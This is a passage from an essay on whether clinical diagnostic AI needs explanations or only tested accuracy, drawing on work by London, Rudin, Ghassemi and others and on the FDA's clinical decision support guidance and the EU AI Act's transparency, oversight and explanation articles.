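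Plausible theories have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until trials showed the theory was false. Researchers tested beta-carotene as a way to prevent lung cancer in people at high risk, but stopped the trial early because more people developed the disease, and more died, in the group taking it than in the comparison group.

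London wants regulators to treat diagnostic systems much as they treat drugs. They would approve a system for particular tasks, require tests on data from several places and trials comparing it with ordinary care, and recheck its accuracy as conditions change. He calls a blanket preference for simpler but less accurate models a "lethal prejudice" because it harms the patients those models misdiagnose.

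This is a good argument against requiring a full account of how a system works, but the comparison with drugs has limits. Lithium is the same substance in every hospital and every year. A diagnostic model can depend on how local nurses mark blood samples, and developers replace language models every few months, so a trial of a system goes out of date much sooner than a drug trial. Most of the favourable results for diagnostic AI also come from written cases or old records, so few of these systems yet meet London's standard for use without an explanation.

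### Reasons added afterwards

Marzyeh Ghassemi, who led the MIT study of doctors' notes, also doubts that explanations make a system safe. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam accept that explanations can help developers study a model's general behaviour. But they object to relying on them for an individual patient, because explanation methods make errors of their own and nobody can tell the physician whether a particular explanation is wrong.

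Even an accurate heat map shows only which areas of an image affected the model's diagnosis. The physician has to guess why, and will tend to assume that the model responded to whatever a physician would have looked for. The map is therefore most reassuring when the physician already agrees with the diagnosis.

Babic, Gerke and colleagues make a related argument in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021). Many explanation methods build a second, simpler model that imitates the opaque one, then present the simpler model's reasons. These may not be the reasons for the opaque model's answer, and two nearly identical patients can receive different explanations. Babic and colleagues conclude that such explanations give physicians a false sense of understanding and do little for accountability. They recommend that regulators focus on how safely and effectively a system performs when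 people use it.

The experiments on anchoring suggest that physicians' reasons have much the same defects. A rule that accepted any plausible explanation would therefore hold software to about the same low standard that physicians meet now.

### Models that people can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin had drawn a different conclusion from the same weaknesses two years earlier, in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead* (2019). If an imitation agrees with the original model for 90% of patients, it explains an answer the original didn't give for the other 10%. If it agreed for everyone, nobody would need the original. Rudin therefore recommends using models that people can read from the start, at least where mistakes are serious. The HEART score is a simple example, since a physician can see how many points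 each item adds and recalculate the total by hand.

Rudin argues that readable models need not be less accurate. When many different models fit the same data about equally well, at least one of them is likely to be simple. She cites a program that American courts used to predict reoffending, which was no more accurate than a few rules about age, sex and past offences.

A well-known medical case supports her. Rich Caruana and colleagues worked with models that predicted which pneumonia patients would die, and the models rated patients with asthma as at lower risk than average. Asthma patients in the records did die less often, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where treatment saved many of them. But a hospital that used the rating to decide whom to send home could have killed people. In a readable model, the researchers could find the asthma term and change it.

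London replies that the prediction was right about deaths under the usual care, and that the mistake would be using it to decide who needs that care. He is right about the prediction, but his remedy would be slow and risky here. The model would have passed an ordinary accuracy test on old records, since asthmatic patients did die less often. Testing would have exposed the problem only in a trial where the model influenced admissions, perhaps after patients had come to harm, so reading the model was quicker and safer.

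How much accuracy a readable model gives up depends on the task. On the pneumonia records, which were tables of measurements, Caruana's group reported in 2015 that a readable model was about as accurate as the opaque ones they tried. The trade-off is less settled for images. Some networks explain a diagnosis by matching parts of the image to stored examples, but what counts as a match can still be unclear. For free text, nobody has built a readable model that can take ordinary notes and name almost any disease. Rudin's rule would sacrifice little accuracy in risk scores, but it would exclude o1, GPT-5 and every other language model that has outperformed physicians on difficult cases.

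Some philosophers have turned London's phrase against him, arguing that a preference for opaque models can itself be a lethal prejudice, because patients benefit only if physicians use the advice well. Suppose that 100 patients have acute coronary syndrome, and an opaque model detects 90 of them while a readable one detects 82. If physicians act on 85% of the opaque model's correct warnings and 95% of the readable model's, they treat about 77 patients when using the opaque model and 78 when using the less accurate, readable one.

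These percentages are invented, and the calculation leaves out false alarms. In the experiments on explanations, displays that made people follow more correct advice often made them follow more incorrect advice too. A hospital would have to measure both effects before it gave up eight detections.

### What a physician with a hunch can supply

Other arguments for asking more of machines concern what stands behind a physician's judgement when the physician cannot give reasons.

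Colleagues can ask a physician what would change their mind, or send them back to the bedside to look again, which may produce information that nobody had before. Asking what caused a hunch is much less useful, because the physician may not know. The influence of a particular piece of information is easier to test in software. If a colleague's note mentioned a possible heart attack, a hospital can delete the note, run the program again several times and see whether the probability changes, whereas a physician who had read the note could not forget it and judge the patient afresh.

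A physician can also be held responsible for a decision based on a hunch. A court or licensing board can ask whether a competent physician would have sent the man home, without tracing the source of the hunch. With software, the developer, the hospital and the physician can each blame the others. It seems unfair to blame a physician for a hidden flaw that no user could have found. It is fairer to blame one who relied on a system for a kind of patient nobody had tested it on. To avoid that mistake, the physician needs the test results more than an explanation of how the model works internally.

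Scale is a stronger reason to treat machines differently. A flaw in a popular model can affect patients at every hospital that uses it, far more people than one physician's odd hunches affect. A second opinion may also catch fewer mistakes if it comes from the same model. If two physicians each miss 10% of heart attacks and their mistakes are independent, only 1% of heart attacks will be missed by both. If two hospitals use the same model and it misses 10%, the second hospital may repeat the first one's mistakes, so close to 10% could be missed by both.

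But scale also makes errors easier to find. A physician who sees 20 heart attacks a year and misses two instead of one cannot tell bad judgement from bad luck, whereas a model that assesses 20,000 and misses 2,000 instead of 1,000 has an obvious problem, provided that somebody follows up the patients and counts the misses. The danger of repeated errors is therefore mainly a reason to monitor the model. Explanations can help investigators, as when heat maps showed that a pneumonia model was responding to bones, but explaining every patient's diagnosis separately is an inefficient way to find a fault that recurs across patients.

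The last argument is that patients are owed reasons. Bjerring and Busch, in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, expect that physicians will have a duty to follow AI systems that become more accurate than physicians. They argue that if nobody can understand how such a system reached its advice, physician and patient cannot properly share the information and deliberation behind a decision.

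*Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare* evaluates explanation using four principles of medical ethics: autonomy, beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and justice. Good test results are direct evidence about benefit and harm, and separate results for different groups of patients are evidence about justice. But accuracy alone cannot satisfy autonomy, because patients cannot choose for themselves if all they know is that the system is usually right.

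To make a choice, patients mostly need a justification for the action. A physician with a hunch can often give one: "I can't tell you what worries me, but this test is safe and a heart attack is dangerous." That is enough for a blood test, but not for drugs that could cause bleeding. Before taking those, the patient could reasonably ask how probable the disease is and what the alternatives are. British law on consent is similar. Since a Supreme Court ruling in 2015, doctors must tell patients about the risks that matter to them and about reasonable alternatives, but need not describe how they thought of the diagnosis.

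Software can provide the same information if its probabilities are sound. How much explanation a patient is owed seems to depend on how much harm the decision could do, regardless of whether a physician or software gave the advice. Reasons matter most when a hospital refuses a patient something, such as a bed or a transplant. Neither a physician's hunch nor a software score would be acceptable without an explanation in those cases, because the patient needs to check that the hospital applied the same standard to everyone.

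### Knowledge that no record holds

Some defenders of clinical intuition think that people who demand reasons misunderstand what experts know. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, argued in the 1980s that beginners follow rules and experts largely stop doing so. An expert sees a whole situation and responds to it, as a good driver takes a bend without calculating a speed. If pressed for rules, the expert can only recite the ones beginners learn, which no longer guide the expert.

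Patricia Benner applied this account to nursing. With Christine Tanner, she described intuition as "understanding without a rationale". On this view, a nurse who has cared for a patient through several nights knows how that person breathes, sleeps and complains, and notices a change before any measurement shows it. This knowledge depends on being with the patient and caring what happens to them. A longer form would not capture it, because the nurse does not hold the knowledge as a list of facts.

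All of this could be true of some nurses and physicians, and it would explain why the neonatal nurses could recognise infection before they could describe it. But it only explains where their knowledge comes from, and doesn't show how often they are right. Researchers can test that by comparing a nurse's worry with what happens to her patients, without asking for her reasons, as they did with gut feelings.

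A defender of intuition could answer that a yes-or-no question about worry is too crude to capture what the nurse knows, or that the studies don't measure some of intuition's benefits, such as comforting a frightened patient. These are good reasons to design better studies, but they do not justify trusting an untested intuition. London's argument applies to intuition as much as to software, and he points out that a computer model is easier to measure and improve than the neural network in a clinician's head.

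### The American condition

Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision support software is exempt from American medical device regulation if it meets four criteria. One is that a health professional can independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that he or she does not rely primarily on the software. The software must also work from medical information, support the professional's decision without replacing his or her judgement, and not analyse medical images or signals such as electrocardiogram traces.

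The US Food and Drug Administration interprets these criteria in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which is guidance and not binding law. In the latest version, issued on 29 January, the FDA (2026) recommends that developers meet the review criterion by providing:

- the intended use, users and patients, and the information the software needs
- a plain-language account of the method and of the data behind it
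- the results of validation studies, including groups of patients for whom performance is untested or varies widely
- relevant facts about the individual patient, including missing or unexpected data.

The guidance adds that it helps to show how the software's logic applied to the patient. A rule-based program can do this exactly, but a language model's account of its own logic may not reflect how it reached its output, and the guidance gives little help with that problem. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a review by the law firm Covington, lists AI among the subjects the agency did not address.

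The FDA holds that software for urgent decisions cannot meet the review criterion, because a hurried professional has no time to check the basis for the software's advice and is more prone to automation bias. The guidance would exempt some programs that estimate a patient's future risk of heart trouble, but not one that predicts an event in the next 24 hours. A program that advised on the man with indigestion tonight would therefore probably count as a device, although Covington notes that the agency has not defined "time critical". Physicians who have time to check the advice can also be misled. The AI-trained physicians in Pakistan had more than 12 minutes per case, and planted errors still misled them.

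A program that fails the criteria can still be sold, but it remains a device, and the FDA can demand evidence that it is safe and effective. An opaque program that reads X-rays can reach hospitals this way. Even a fully understandable one would be a device, because it analyses images. American law thus comes close to Rudin's position for software that seeks the exemption and to London's for the rest.

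### The European articles

The European Union's AI Act applies its main requirements to "high-risk" systems, which include most AI that needs outside certification as a medical device. Article 13 requires these systems to be transparent enough for users to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". It also requires instructions that state the system's accuracy and how the developer measured it, but it does not require the system to give a reason for each diagnosis. The appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information* describes explanation techniques as one way to help meet the article's requirements.

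Article 14 requires human oversight. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop the system. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness.

None of these three articles applies to medical devices yet. An amending law, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), took effect in July 2026 and changed the dates. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and the triage of emergency patients, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Morgan Lewis' *Recent EU and UK Medical Devices Developments* (2026) confirms that the later date covers medical devices. The amending law generally exempts systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design changes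 significantly.

Article 86 gives individuals a narrow right to an explanation. It covers decisions that significantly affect a person and rest on the output of a system listed in Annex III. The person can ask for an explanation of the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". Most diagnostic devices are high-risk because they are regulated products, not because Annex III lists them. So the man with indigestion might be entitled to an explanation if triage software left him waiting for hours, but not if a diagnostic device missed his heart attack. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, adds that the article matters only where EU data protection law does not already give a right to an explanation.

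This right, set out in Article 86, still appears to start on 2 August 2026, as originally planned. The delay covers only sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and Article 86 is in another chapter. But patients may be unable to use the right before December 2027, because the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those delayed.

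The duties for medical devices could also be reduced before they take effect. The amending law requires the European Commission to specify, by 2 August 2027, where product law already protects people well enough to replace parts of the Act. A separate Commission proposal from December 2025 would remove medical devices from most of the Act, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. The European Parliament is due to vote in December 2026 on the revision of the device rules, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026).

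The table compares what the rules require.

| Rule | Reasons | Measured performance | Uncertainty and limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA review criterion | The basis of each recommendation | Results of validation studies | Missing data; untested groups |
| FDA device regulation | No general requirement | Evidence of safety and effectiveness | Varies by device |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Enough to interpret the output | Accuracy and how it was measured | Known circumstances that create risks |
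| AI Act, Article 14 | Enough to oversee the system | None | Awareness of limits and automation bias |
| AI Act, Article 15 | None | Appropriate accuracy and robustness | None |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | None | None |

None of these rules specifically requires a calibrated probability for each patient. A developer could report that a system is right 83% of the time, and a physician would still not know whether the man's own risk is 5% or 47%.
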